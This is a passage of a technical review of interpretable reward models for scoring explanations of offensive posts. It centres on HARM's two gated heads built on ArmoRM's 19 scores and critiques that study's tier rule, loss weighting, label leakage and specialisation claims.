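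One reward model makes its treatment of offensive language directly visible. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a model called SARM whose reward is a sum over named features. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-describes a language model's hidden state as a small set of active features out of tens of thousands, supplies the features, and each has one learned weight:

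r(x, y) = Σᵢ zᵢ · wᵢ

Here zᵢ is how strongly feature i is active in the text and wᵢ is its weight. GPT-4o named the features by reading the texts that activated them. It called feature 13950 derogatory and offensive, and its weight is −0.000828.

Since the weight is the same for every input, the feature lowers the reward wherever it is active, whether in a hateful joke or an explanation of one. SARM's weights therefore have the same limit as the single linear head in the earlier example. The layers beneath the weights may get around this limit, because they process the whole exchange and could activate the feature less when the text condemns a slur than when it uses one. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. The feature's name is also imprecise, since the texts that activate it include a mild joke about the British and the Germans in a bar and advice to live frugally under an alias.

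### What people preferred

Whether ArmoRM's low agreement with the rule is a fault depends on whether people share the rule's preferences. The 200-item human check mentioned earlier gives evidence on that. Vecchi and colleagues chose the items to cover a wide range of content. Each item was a post with three explanations from one model. Each went to three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who saw the explanations in random order and ranked them from most to least faithful, giving 600 annotations in total.

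The researchers discarded 257 of them and kept 343, from 26 people. They rejected annotators who showed at least two signs of carelessness, such as always ranking in the same order, finishing too fast to have read the text, or calling an explanation unfaithful and then ranking it first. None of these checks depends on which explanation belonged to which tier, so the filter did not create a preference for Tier 3. Annotators had little time to think, though. The researchers based pay on a minute and a half per item, and reading the three explanations, about 300 words in total, takes most of that time at an ordinary pace.

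The instructions may have favoured Tier 3 slightly, because they defined a faithful explanation as one that accurately points out the offensive content and gave a stereotype as the first example of such content. Hu and Lee (2026) make a similar assumption in *HateXScore*, which grades explanations of hate speech on four points, including whether they identify the protected group. Three experts with moderation experience judged 600 explanations by GPT-4o, half of them about text that was not hateful, and their judgments agreed well with *HateXScore*'s automatic scores. By contrast, raters in *Explain the Flag* (2026), another study of hate-speech explanations, found that some explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was.

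The table compares the human preferences with those of the two reward models. Each figure is the share of comparisons that agree with the rule.

| Posts | Comparison | People | ArmoRM | URM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Offensive | Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 60% | 34% | 25% |
| Offensive | Tier 3 over Tier 2 | 59% | 28% | 23% |
| Non-offensive | Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 64% | 68% | 67% |
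| Non-offensive | Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 63% | 64% | 65% |

On offensive posts, people preferred Tier 3 and ranked the other two about equally. Converted into average ranks, where 1 is best, their preferences were 1.81 for Tier 3, 2.11 for Tier 2 and 2.08 for Tier 1. That fits what Gemma and Falcon did when they were given only the label, since a wrong reason for condemning a post may be no better than missing the offence. On non-offensive posts, the average ranks were 1.85 for Tier 3, 1.88 for Tier 2 and 2.27 for Tier 1. Almost all the improvement there comes from the label, probably because it keeps the model from making an accusation.

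Only 21% of the rankings on offensive posts followed the full order of Tier 3, Tier 2, Tier 1. Three explanations can be ranked in six ways, so random ranking would produce this order 17% of the time. If about half of the 343 annotations concern offensive posts, the 21% has a margin of error of six points, so it is compatible with chance. The evidence for a preference for Tier 3 over each of the other tiers is stronger. In the study's tests, both preferences were well outside what chance would produce. But the published statistics suggest that these tests treated all 343 annotations as independent, although many concern the same item and only 26 people made them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the tests indicate.

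### Using the rule as truth

ArmoRM still does badly on offensive posts when its choices are compared with people's. People preferred Tier 3 to Tier 2 in 59% of cases and ArmoRM did in 28%, a 31-point gap that is too large to blame on a small sample. On non-offensive posts, ArmoRM agreed with people about as often as could be expected from the rule, so there is no sign of a problem there. The failure is specific to offensive posts, where ArmoRM undervalues explanations that name the stereotype.

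The rule is less reliable as a standard for individual pairs. Its estimated accuracy depends on how often annotators recognised the more faithful explanation. If they always did, Tier 3 would be better than Tier 1 on 60% of offensive posts, and the rule would mislabel the other 40%. If they did so 70% of the time, the rule would be right on 75% of posts. If they did so only 60% of the time, the rule could be right on every post, and the disagreements would all be human error. Repeated judgments of the same item could narrow this range, but the filter left fewer than two per item, and Vecchi and colleagues don't report how often annotators agreed with each other. Human judgments don't support the rule at all for ranking Tier 2 above Tier 1 on offensive posts.

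This matters for any scorer that learns from the rule. HARM matches the rule on about 80% of pairs, more often than the people in the study did. That could mean that HARM avoids the noise in human rankings, or that it has learnt to recognise how an explanation was produced. The tiers do differ in ways a scorer could learn. Tier 1 explanations are the longest on average for all four writing models, and Tier 3 explanations are the most repetitive in wording. A scorer that learnt to reward stock phrases about harmful stereotypes would do well on the rule's pairs for offensive posts, even where the explanation names the wrong stereotype or, as with the stamps, blames the person who reported the post.

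Vecchi and colleagues describe the rule as a probe for one specific failure and warn against treating it as error-free. They also note that HARM may amplify the habits of the people who labelled SBIC. They had human rankings for 200 items and could have tested each scorer more directly against those, but they checked the scorers only against the rule.

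## HARM's two heads and gate, step by step

To fix the low scores ArmoRM gives faithful explanations, Vecchi and colleagues trained a very small model that combines ArmoRM's 19 scores in a new way, leaving ArmoRM itself unchanged. They trained the gate of the main version, HARM-MOE-Off, on preference pairs and offensiveness labels. A second version, HARM-MOE-Un, has the same parts but uses no offensiveness labels.

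### From an explanation to 19 scores

HARM scores one explanation at a time. ArmoRM receives a post with a request to explain why it is or is not offensive, followed by the explanation as the answer. The request leaves out the offensiveness label, the stereotype, and the instruction to be concise that the models that wrote the explanations received. ArmoRM's 19 heads then score the answer, and the scores form a vector, v.

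HARM uses only ArmoRM's 19 scores, without its gate or verbosity correction. The code in ArmoRM's documentation returns these scores separately. Dropping the verbosity correction need not bring back the preference for long answers, because verbosity is one of the 19 scores and HARM can give it a negative weight.

HARM evaluates an explanation using only those 19 scores from ArmoRM, so it can separate good explanations from bad ones only where the scores differ. For example, an explanation that names the right stereotype gets the same reward as one that invents a stereotype if their 19 scores match. None of the scores measures whether an explanation identifies what makes a post offensive. The closest are general ones such as correctness and truthfulness.

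### Two filtered heads

Each head first passes v through a filter, which multiplies every score by a number between 0 and 1. For the offensive head, which Vecchi and colleagues call the negative expert and mark "neg", the formula is

g_neg = σ(W_g,neg · v + b_g,neg) ⊙ v

W_g,neg is a table of 19 × 19 learned weights, b_g,neg is a list of 19 learned constants (biases), σ is the logistic function applied to each of the 19 results, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item. The non-offensive head, marked "pos", has the same formula with its own weights:

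g_pos = σ(W_g,pos · v + b_g,pos) ⊙ v

A second layer in each head turns the 19 filtered scores into one number:

s_pos = W_s,pos · g_pos + b_s,pos

s_neg = W_s,neg · g_neg + b_s,neg

The filter can only shrink a score or remove it. The scoring layer can also enlarge a score or change its sign, because its weights can be any size and can be negative. With the filter, how much one score counts depends on the other 18. A head can count complexity heavily when the safety score is low and almost ignore it when the safety score is high, which a plain weighted sum cannot do.

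### The gate and the final reward

The gate reads the same 19 scores. It turns them into two weights with a softmax:

[p1, p2] = softmax(W_p · v + b_p)

The final reward blends the two head scores and multiplies the result by a learned number β:

R = β · (p1 · s_pos + p2 · s_neg)

Vecchi and colleagues use the word "gating" for the filters as well, and call the gate "output mixing".

Here is the whole calculation with invented numbers and only two of the 19 scores. Suppose ArmoRM scores an explanation 0.60 for complexity and 0.30 for safety.

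1. The offensive head's filter multiplies these by 0.9 and 0.5, leaving 0.54 and 0.15. With scoring weights of 4 and −2, the head's score is 2.16 − 0.30 = 1.86.
2. The non-offensive head's filter multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.8, leaving 0.30 and 0.24. With scoring weights of 1 and 3, its score is 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02.
3. The gate gives the non-offensive head a weight of 0.2 and the offensive head 0.8. The blend is 0.2 × 1.02 + 0.8 × 1.86 = 1.69.
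4. If β is 10, the reward is 16.9.

A reward of that size is realistic. Vecchi and colleagues print rewards from both HARM and ArmoRM for three posts. HARM's run from about 10 to 31, while ArmoRM's run from about 0.004 to 0.15. HARM's margins within a pair are often large too, and a lead of 10 points corresponds to a preference probability above 0.9999.

Wang and colleagues used a similar multiplier in ArmoRM. HARM's scoring layers could do the same scaling without β, because their weights can grow to any size, but β may still make training easier.

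### Where the 841 parameters are

Vecchi and colleagues print the formulas without biases, which would give 799 parameters. They report 841, which is the count if every layer has biases.

| Part | Weights | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two filters | 2 × 19 × 19 = 722 | 2 × 19 = 38 | 760 |
| Two scoring layers | 2 × 19 = 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Gate | 2 × 19 = 38 | 2 | 40 |
| β | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| HARM | 799 | 42 | 841 |

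Nine tenths of the parameters are in the filters. With two heads, the weights depend only on the difference between the gate's two outputs, so the gate is in effect a logistic classifier with 20 parameters that predicts from ArmoRM's scores whether the post is offensive.

### Six losses

The preference pairs follow the rule that ranks explanations by how much their writers knew. Vecchi and colleagues compute a separate Bradley–Terry loss for each kind of pair:

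- Tier 2 over Tier 1, Tier 3 over Tier 1, and Tier 3 over Tier 2, for offensive posts;
- Tier 2 over Tier 1 and Tier 3 over Tier 1, for non-offensive posts.

A sixth loss, L_gate, is the squared error between the gate's output and the post's offensiveness label. The total is a weighted sum:

L_total = Σₖ λₖ · Lₖ

Separate losses let the developers weight some comparisons more than others or switch them off. They tried every λ at 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives 729 combinations. The best combination keeps only the gate loss and the two Bradley–Terry losses that compare Tier 3 with Tier 1, and switches off the other three. The version of HARM-MOE-Off that Vecchi and colleagues compare with other scorers also learned only from Tier 3 and Tier 1 explanations.

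They also learned the λs during training, using a published method that learns a variance for each loss and gives more weight to losses with a smaller variance. The gate loss ended with the lowest log-variance, −2.25, and the loss for Tier 3 over Tier 2 with the highest, −0.47. Vecchi and colleagues read this as the gate loss getting the least weight, but a lower log-variance means more weight, so the gate loss should have got about six times as much as the loss for Tier 3 over Tier 2. The larger weight isn't evidence that the gate loss is useful, because the method favours any loss whose values are small, and squared errors on labels between 0 and 1 usually are.

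HARM-MOE-Un is HARM-MOE-Off without L_gate. Its formulas don't distinguish between the two heads, so the random starting values determine which head, if either, ends up handling offensive posts. In HARM-MOE-Off, the labels determine which gate output corresponds to which kind of post, and the heads are named after this assignment.

### The labels train only the gate

The squared-error loss depends only on the gate's weights and ArmoRM's fixed scores, so it trains only the gate. The heads learn only from preference pairs, through the blended reward, and every pair trains both heads. No loss requires the offensive head to judge explanations of offensive posts better than the other head, or even to differ from it.

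The supervised gate may also separate the heads less sharply than its description suggests. Vecchi and colleagues write that the loss aligns W_p · v, the gate's output before the softmax, with the labels, but they give no formula for the loss. If the targets for the two outputs are 0 and 1, a gate that matched them perfectly would produce softmax weights of 0.27 and 0.73, leaving more than a quarter of the weight with the wrong head. If the loss instead applies after the softmax, the weights can get close to 0 and 1.

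Both the labels and the Bradley–Terry losses train the gate. The Bradley–Terry losses shift the preferred explanation's weight towards the head that scores it higher, and the rejected explanation's weight towards the head that scores it lower. This can conflict with L_gate, which has the same target for every explanation of a post because the label belongs to the post.

### When the gate alone creates a preference

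HARM's gate is response-conditioned, and its formulas have a consequence that Vecchi and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose that two explanations of the same post get identical head scores: 1 from the non-offensive head and 3 from the offensive head. The gate gives explanation A weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and explanation B weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With β = 1,

R_A = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6

R_B = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8

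A scores 0.8 higher, which gives it a preference probability of 0.69. The preference comes entirely from the gate, since each head scores the two equally. This is an inference from the formulas, and it doesn't show how often it happens in the trained model.

In general, the margin splits exactly into two parts:

R_A − R_B = β · [Σₖ p̄ₖ · Δsₖ + Δp2 · (s̄_neg − s̄_pos)]

A bar means the average over the two explanations, and Δ means A's value minus B's. The first part comes from the change in each head's score. The second comes from the gate and equals the change in the offensive head's weight times the gap between the two heads' average scores. In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

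With a prompt-conditioned gate, Δp2 is always 0, so the second part is also 0. Wang and colleagues assume such a gate when they measure contributions in *Beyond Routing Weights*. Applied to HARM, their measure would give both heads a contribution of 0 in the example, leaving out the whole reason A won.

If the offensive head always scores higher, the gate's part of the margin can't be right for both offensive and harmless posts. Suppose an offensive post has a Tier 1 explanation that treats it as harmless and a Tier 3 explanation that treats it as offensive. The gate will probably give the offensive head more weight for the Tier 3 explanation, which then wins, as it should under the rule. But when a Tier 1 explanation wrongly treats a harmless post as offensive, the same mechanism rewards that explanation. To get both cases right, either the heads' own scoring of the explanations has to outweigh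 the gate's part, or which head scores higher has to vary from post to post.

The supervised loss works against this effect, because a gate that matched the labels perfectly would give all explanations of a post the same weights, as a prompt-conditioned gate does. HARM's gate can't do that reliably, because ArmoRM's 19 marks reflect the content of both the explanation and the post. An explanation that mistakes a racist joke for harmless wordplay may well get marks similar to those for an explanation of a harmless post.

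HARM's gate could have depended only on the post without adding parameters. ArmoRM's gate produces 19 weights from the prompt alone, and the released model returns them alongside the scores. A gate for HARM that took those 19 weights as input instead of v would also have 40 parameters. It is unclear whether the weights contain enough information to tell offensive posts from harmless ones, since ArmoRM's developers never trained them for that. A gate could instead take ArmoRM's full hidden state at the end of the prompt as input. It would need 8,194 parameters, far fewer than the largest model that Vecchi and colleagues compared with HARM has.

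### Why they chose two heads

Vecchi and colleagues treat judging explanations as two tasks, one for offensive posts and one for non-offensive posts. They take the idea from earlier work on hate speech detection, in which specialised units for sentiment improved the detector, and hypothesise that a similar division is best for a reward model. They build this division into the supervised version and use the unsupervised version to test whether it appears without labels.

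They also argue that different criteria matter most for different inputs, and that activating only the relevant part of a model improves specialisation, reduces interference and saves computation. HARM could gain the first two benefits, but it doesn't save computation because it computes both heads for every explanation. The heads need very little computation compared with ArmoRM's language model.

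Interpretability is their other reason. Since ArmoRM's scores have names, they can look up how much weight each head puts on coherence or safety. The filters make this harder to read than it is for a single weighted sum. The weight that score i finally gets is

cᵢ = β · (p1 · W_s,pos,i · f_pos,i + p2 · W_s,neg,i · f_neg,i)

where f_pos,i and f_neg,i are the two filters' values for that score. All four of p1, p2, f_pos,i and f_neg,i change from one explanation to the next. A large scoring weight on safety therefore matters little if the filter is usually almost closed for safety.

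### The comparison models

Vecchi and colleagues trained two simpler designs on the same 19 scores, to check whether the two heads are worth having.

HARM-Linear is a single weighted sum of 19 scores. Its 21 parameters are the 19 weights, a bias and a multiplier, and only the weights affect the ranking. It is the single linear head from the earlier example.

HARM-MLP is an ordinary neural network with no division into experts. The version in the main comparison has 71,170 parameters, about 85 times as many as HARM. That total fits two hidden layers of 256 units:

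- 19 × 256 + 256 = 5,120 for the first layer
- 256 × 256 + 256 = 65,792 for the second
- 256 + 1 = 257 for the output
- 1 for the multiplier

They also tried widths from 128 to 2,048 units, and average accuracy hardly changed. With the same layout, those widths give about 19,000 to 4.2 million parameters.

The two models compared with HARM differ from it in more than the number of heads. HARM-Linear lacks the second head, the gate and the filters, so if HARM beats it, any of the three could be the cause. The filters are a plausible cause because they let one head treat a score differently depending on the others. ArmoRM also has near-duplicate scores, such as two for helpfulness. One filtered head could reward the first copy when the other scores suggest an offensive post and penalise the second when they suggest a harmless one. This is close to what the two heads and the gate are meant to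 do.

Vecchi and colleagues do not report two models that would have distinguished these explanations. One is a single filtered head with no gate, which would have 401 parameters. The other has two plain linear heads with HARM's gate and no filters, and would have 81.

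## What HARM's experiments show about routing and specialisation

Vecchi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the tier rule, so that rule's weaknesses affect every HARM figure below. Their main experiment compares the two gated versions of HARM with a single linear head and an ordinary neural network. All four take the same 19 ArmoRM scores as input, so the differences in their accuracy give some idea of what the heads and the gate add.

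### Accuracy with and without a gate

The researchers divided the training part of SBIC-Explain into ten folds and tested each model on every fold in turn, training it on the other nine. The models learned only from pairs of one Tier 3 and one Tier 1 explanation. The overall figure is the average of the accuracies on offensive and non-offensive posts.

| Scorer | Parameters trained on the rule | All posts | Non-offensive | Offensive |
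|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | none | 52.4% | 66.0% | 39.2% |
| HARM-Linear | 21 | 74.9% | 76.0% | 74.0% |
| HARM-MLP | 71,170 | 79.5% | 82.5% | 76.7% |
| HARM-MOE-Un (no labels) | 841 | 80.3% | 84.0% | 76.8% |
| HARM-MOE-Off (supervised gate) | 841 | 80.4% | 83.6% | 77.3% |

The supervised version of HARM scores 28 points higher than ArmoRM, and the linear head, with no gate or experts, accounts for 22.5 of those points, or four fifths. ArmoRM's 19 scores therefore already carried most of the information needed to follow the rule, and the failure was in how ArmoRM combined them. The comparison somewhat favours all the HARM models, because they were trained on the rule's pairs and ArmoRM was not.

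The linear head's success also bears on whether offensive and non-offensive posts need separate heads. In the earlier example, where a feature is a merit on one kind of post and a fault on the other, a single linear head could do no better than 50%. Here, one set of 19 weights ranked Tier 3 above Tier 1 on 81.9% of the offensive pairs and 79.8% of the non-offensive ones. The features that distinguish preferred explanations must therefore mostly count in the same direction on both kinds of post. Length may be one of them, since Tier 1 explanations average about 119 words across the four writing models and Tier 3 explanations about 100, and ArmoRM has a verbosity score. Vecchi and colleagues don't report how often the shorter explanation is the preferred one, so it is hard to say how accurately length alone would rank the pairs.

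The neural network is 4.6 points better than the linear head, and the gated models are just under one point better than the neural network. Together these gains remove about a fifth of the linear head's errors, a worthwhile improvement. But most of the improvement comes from letting the scores interact, which the neural network does without any experts.

The researchers compared the models' scores on the ten folds with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which pools two models' scores, ranks them, and checks whether one model's ranks are higher than chance would explain. Every pair of models differed significantly except the two gated ones (p = 0.58). The test is only a rough guide here because it treats the ten scores as independent, although any two training sets share most of their data. This exaggerates certainty. The test also ignores that the models were evaluated on the same folds, which makes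 a small but consistent difference harder to detect. Neither problem matters much for the two gated models, because a difference of 0.1 points would be negligible even if it were real.

HARM's lead over the neural network is statistically solid, but it may be partly due to tuning. All the models used the same optimiser and learning rate, 0.0025, although the much larger network might do better with a different rate. In a separate set of runs, networks of the same size averaged 71% accuracy and ranged from 59% to 81%. The network's accuracy evidently depends a good deal on training, and its best run matched HARM. Vecchi and colleagues did not try a network of HARM's size, which would have one hidden layer of about 40 units. They did show that HARM is slightly more accurate with about one eighty-fifth of the parameters. That is a real advantage, but a small one in practice, because ArmoRM's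 language model is far larger than both.

HARM's supervised version beats the linear head by 7.6 points on non-offensive posts but by only 3.3 on offensive ones. Its gap between the two kinds of post is therefore 6.3 points, compared with 2.0 for the linear head. These figures don't support Vecchi and colleagues' suggestion that modular models help with offensive posts, which are harder for every model.

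### The comparison that the linear head wins

The smaller gain on offensive posts has a specific cause, which the accuracies for each comparison make visible.

| Posts | Comparison | Linear | MLP | MOE-Un | MOE-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive | Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 72.2% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| Non-offensive | Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 79.8% | 85.9% | 87.3% | 87.0% |
| Offensive | Tier 2 over Tier 1 | 66.9% | 64.9% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
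| Offensive | Tier 3 over Tier 1 | 81.9% | 85.8% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| Offensive | Tier 3 over Tier 2 | 73.1% | 79.3% | 79.9% | 80.7% |

On offensive posts, the linear head ranks Tier 2 above Tier 1 in 66.9% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for both gated models. The folds contain tens of thousands of these pairs, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the only comparison in which routing may hurt. However, the neural network, which has no gate, also does 2.0 points worse than the linear head, so most of the gated models' 2.6-point loss seems to come with flexibility in general.

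A likely reason is that none of the models trained on Tier 2 explanations. A model that fits the contrast between Tier 3 and Tier 1 more closely may learn to reward features specific to Tier 3 explanations of offensive posts, such as a named stereotype, which Tier 2 explanations often lack. That would help it rank Tier 3 above Tier 2 but not Tier 2 above Tier 1, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The loss may not matter, since the human annotators preferred Tier 2 in only 48% of these cases.

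Vecchi and colleagues print HARM's rewards for explanations of four offensive posts, which show the same unevenness. Tier 3 outscores Tier 1 on all four posts, by between 9 and 16 points, but Tier 2 outscores Tier 1 on only two. For the paracetamol joke, HARM gives Tier 2 the highest reward, 31.08 against 28.02 for Tier 3. Yet the Tier 2 explanation is muddled and says the joke implies that people of African descent are "white", whereas the Tier 3 explanation correctly names the stereotype about work. A lead of 3.06 points corresponds to a preference probability above 0.95, so HARM strongly prefers the worse explanation here. One example cannot show how common such errors are, but one would expect this error from a scorer that had learned to reward firm accusations of racism.

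### Training pairs matter more than gate labels

The choice of training pairs affects accuracy far more than the choice between a supervised and an unsupervised gate. On the separate test set, the supervised version scored 80.7% after training on Tiers 1 and 3, 77.5% with all tiers, 72.1% with Tiers 1 and 2, and 65.5% with Tiers 2 and 3. Accuracy also depends on which model wrote the training explanations. When HARM was trained on Tiers 1 and 3 from a single writing model, accuracy ranged from 70.9% (Gemma) to 76.8% (Falcon) on a test set that covered all four writing models. HARM evidently learns some habits of particular writing models that do not carry over to others.

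The version of HARM trained on Tiers 2 and 3 got all its preference pairs from offensive posts, because the rule treats those tiers as equal on non-offensive ones. Overall accuracy is the average over the two kinds of post, so the published figures imply an accuracy of about 76% on offensive posts and about 55% on non-offensive ones. ArmoRM, with no training on the rule, reaches 66% on non-offensive posts. What HARM learns from offensive posts alone therefore transfers badly to non-offensive ones, which is the best sign in these experiments that the two kinds might need different scoring. The poor transfer could also be due to how the pairs were written. The writers of both explanations knew the label, so the model saw no examples in which one explanation gets the verdict wrong, and a wrong verdict is the main fault that the rule penalises on non-offensive posts.

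The gate labels hardly matter by comparison. After the grid search over 729 settings of the loss weights, Vecchi and colleagues trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict a setting's accuracy from its six weights. They then measured how much each weight contributed to the prediction. These importances add up to 1:

- Tier 3 over Tier 1 on non-offensive posts has an importance of 0.685.
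- The other four preference losses have importances between 0.044 and 0.106.
- The gate loss has the lowest, 0.037, and its weight has a correlation of only 0.019 with accuracy.

The best setting reached 80.61%, and the fifth best, which has no gate loss, reached 80.49%. Nine of the ten best settings include the gate loss, but so do two thirds of all settings, and chance alone would put nine or more of them in the top ten about one time in ten. Vecchi and colleagues ranked the settings by their accuracy on the test set, so the best setting's figure is slightly inflated, and gaps of a tenth of a point between settings mean very little.

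### What the learned loss weights mean

The researchers also let training choose the loss weights, and this version reached at most 78.7%. The method's formula shows why their reading of the learned weights, mentioned earlier, is the wrong way round. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, gave each loss L a learned variance σ² and minimised, for a regression loss,

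L / (2σ²) + log σ

The first term shrinks as the variance grows, and the second stops the variance from growing without limit. In practice the network learns s = log σ², so the weight on the loss is proportional to e^(−s) and increases as s becomes more negative. Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives σ² = L, so at the optimum the weight is inversely proportional to the loss. *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues, 2024) derives the same kind of inverse relation and builds a weighting method on it.

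| Loss | Learned log-variance | e^(−s) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | −2.247 | 9.5 |
| Offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 1 | −1.524 | 4.6 |
| Non-offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 1 | −1.209 | 3.4 |
| Offensive, Tier 2 over Tier 1 | −1.177 | 3.2 |
| Non-offensive, Tier 2 over Tier 1 | −0.778 | 2.2 |
| Offensive, Tier 3 over Tier 2 | −0.473 | 1.6 |

Unless Vecchi and colleagues' code departs from the method they cite, the learned weights agree with the grid search, because the three losses with the largest learned weights are the same three that the best grid setting keeps. Vecchi and colleagues remarked that the two disagreed somewhat.

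This agreement is little evidence of whether the gate labels are useful, since the weights only follow the size of the losses. The learned values may also depend on their starting values. In an image-recognition experiment by Kirchdorfer and colleagues, weights with the usual starting values needed about 100 epochs, a quarter of the training, to catch up with weights that started near their final values.

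### Transfer to Civil Comments

All of these results come from SBIC posts. To test HARM on other data, Vecchi and colleagues used Civil Comments, a Google dataset of online comments scored for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat. They took comments that scored at least 0.75 on one of these qualities and matched each with a comment that scored low on the same one. This gave 3,946 high-scoring and 3,946 low-scoring comments, 93% of them in the toxicity and insult categories. Falcon then wrote a Tier 1 explanation from the comment alone and a Tier 2 explanation with the label in its prompt. The dataset has no written stereotypes, so there is no Tier 3.

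HARM-MOE-Off preferred Tier 2 in 66% of the pairs, compared with 53% for ArmoRM and 15% for the language-model judges, with ties again counted as failures. HARM led ArmoRM in all six categories. The gap was widest for identity attacks (68% against 39%) and sexually explicit comments (57% against 28%), although those categories have only 120 and 58 comments. Both models were less accurate on the new data than on SBIC, where HARM scored 73% and ArmoRM 62%, but HARM kept its lead.

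HARM does transfer, but only narrowly. Falcon had also written a quarter of HARM's training explanations, so only the comments were new to HARM, not the style of the explanations. For the offensive half of the comments, the test rewards a preference for Tier 2 that people did not show on SBIC.

This test also provides no evidence about routing, because Vecchi and colleagues ran only the supervised gated version. On SBIC, the linear head is about three points behind HARM here, averaged over the two kinds of post. If the gap were the same on Civil Comments, a model with 21 parameters would reach about 63% and account for most of HARM's lead over ArmoRM.

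### Does the gate follow the post or the explanation?

As evidence for specialisation, Vecchi and colleagues correlated the gate's weights on the test set with each post's offensiveness label. A correlation of 1 would mean that the offensive head's weight rises exactly linearly with the label, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

| Explanations | Supervised gate | Unsupervised gate |
|---|---|---|
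| Tier 1 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Tier 2 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Tier 3 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The non-offensive head has the same correlations with the opposite sign, because the two weights always sum to 1. The unsupervised gate has no built-in offensive head, so "offensive head" here means whichever head gets more weight on offensive posts. Even so, correlations of 0.48 to 0.73 are too large to result from this naming choice. Vecchi and colleagues conclude that specialisation emerges without explicit guidance and that supervision strengthens it by 16.6% on average.

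The gate's input includes the explanation as well as the post, and the explanations often reveal the label. The writers of the Tier 2 and Tier 3 explanations had the label in their prompts. All eight unsanitised Tier 3 explanations that Vecchi and colleagues print describe the post as offensive, usually in the first sentence. The gate could get the label from such an explanation without using the post.

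Researchers who study written explanations call this label leakage. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts an explanation as leaking when a language model can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By that test, about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset leaked, and about 97% in another. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault, and it would be odd to explain why a post is offensive without saying that it is.

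Explanations that restate the answer can distort measurements of quality. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) scored explanations of answers to yes-or-no questions with several existing quality measures. One measure gave 0.41 to a sentence that merely restated the answer and 0.14 to the facts that people had listed in support of it. HARM's gate correlations could be distorted in the same way, since a gate that responds only to an explanation's verdict would look like a good detector of offensive posts.

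The table shows that some of this is happening. The posts and the gate are the same in every row. Only the label line in the writer's prompt changes between Tier 1 and Tier 2, and the supervised gate's correlation rises from 0.59 to 0.78. That increase must come from the text of the explanation.

The Tier 3 correlation of 0.82 is also suspiciously high, given how noisy the labels are. *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced SBIC, reports that three workers judged each post. They agreed about offensiveness 76% of the time, and Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.51. If one treats α as the reliability of a single worker, the average of three workers has a reliability of about 0.76, and even a perfect judge of the posts would have a correlation of only about 0.87 with the labels. This is a rough estimate, since HARM's developers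 kept only some of the posts. Still, 0.82 would be remarkable for a gate with 20 effective parameters and 19 general-purpose scores if it had to predict the workers' judgements from the post alone.

Leakage affects the Tier 1 figures less, because the model writing the explanations did not know the label. But each explanation still contains that model's own verdict, which is often right, so the gate could get much of its 0.59 by following that verdict. Hase and colleagues handled leakage by measuring explanations that leak separately from those that don't. Vecchi and colleagues don't report such a breakdown.

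The same problem weakens the claim that the unsupervised gate had no guidance. The gate was trained without a gate loss, but the labels had shaped the text of every Tier 2 and Tier 3 explanation, and the model trained on thousands of the Tier 3 explanations.

This affects how the heads can be labelled. If the gate mostly follows the verdict, the "offensive" head handles explanations with an offensive verdict, and the other head handles those with a non-offensive verdict. Two explanations of the same racist joke could then go mainly to different heads, and the head for non-offensive content would score the explanation with the wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM avoids this because its gate takes only the prompt, so the answer can't change the gate's weights.

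### What the heads learned

Vecchi and colleagues also measured how important each of ArmoRM's 19 scores is in the best supervised model, combining the filter, scoring and gate weights separately for offensive and non-offensive content. HelpSteer's coherence, complexity and helpfulness scores count heavily for both. The scores for safety, correctness and truthfulness count more for offensive content. Overall quality, code style and UltraFeedback's helpfulness score count for little. The filters also let more through for offensive content, with an average of 0.42 against 0.30 for non-offensive content.

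Vecchi and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming more careful and putting more emphasis on accuracy when the content is harmful. The weights are consistent with that reading, but also with others. Two of the 19 scores are called helpfulness, and only one came out as important. When two inputs largely duplicate each other, training can put the weight on either, so a low weight doesn't mean that the quality is unimportant. A stronger weight on safety for offensive content could mean that the head rewards safe wording, or that it reverses ArmoRM's preference for such wording. Vecchi and colleagues don't say which in their discussion.

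The filters add another difficulty, because a score's effective weight changes from one explanation to the next. Nadaf faced a milder form of this problem with ArmoRM, whose weights change only with the prompt, and chose not to reduce its gate to a single fixed set of weights because the result would be misleading.

Complexity matters in both heads. Vecchi and colleagues connect it with deeper reasoning, and they ran readability formulas on the explanations to support this. Tier 3 explanations average 25.1 on the Flesch scale, where lower means harder to read, against 29.3 for Tier 1 and 29.2 for Tier 2. But the Flesch formula uses only syllables per word and words per sentence, so a phrase such as "perpetuates harmful stereotypes" lowers the score whatever the quality of the reasoning. A head that rewards complexity may be responding to the vocabulary of Tier 3.

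HARM's experiments do not show functional specialisation, because Vecchi and colleagues report no accuracy for either head alone. Testing for it requires four accuracy figures, one for each head on each kind of post, which could be measured on the trained model without further training.

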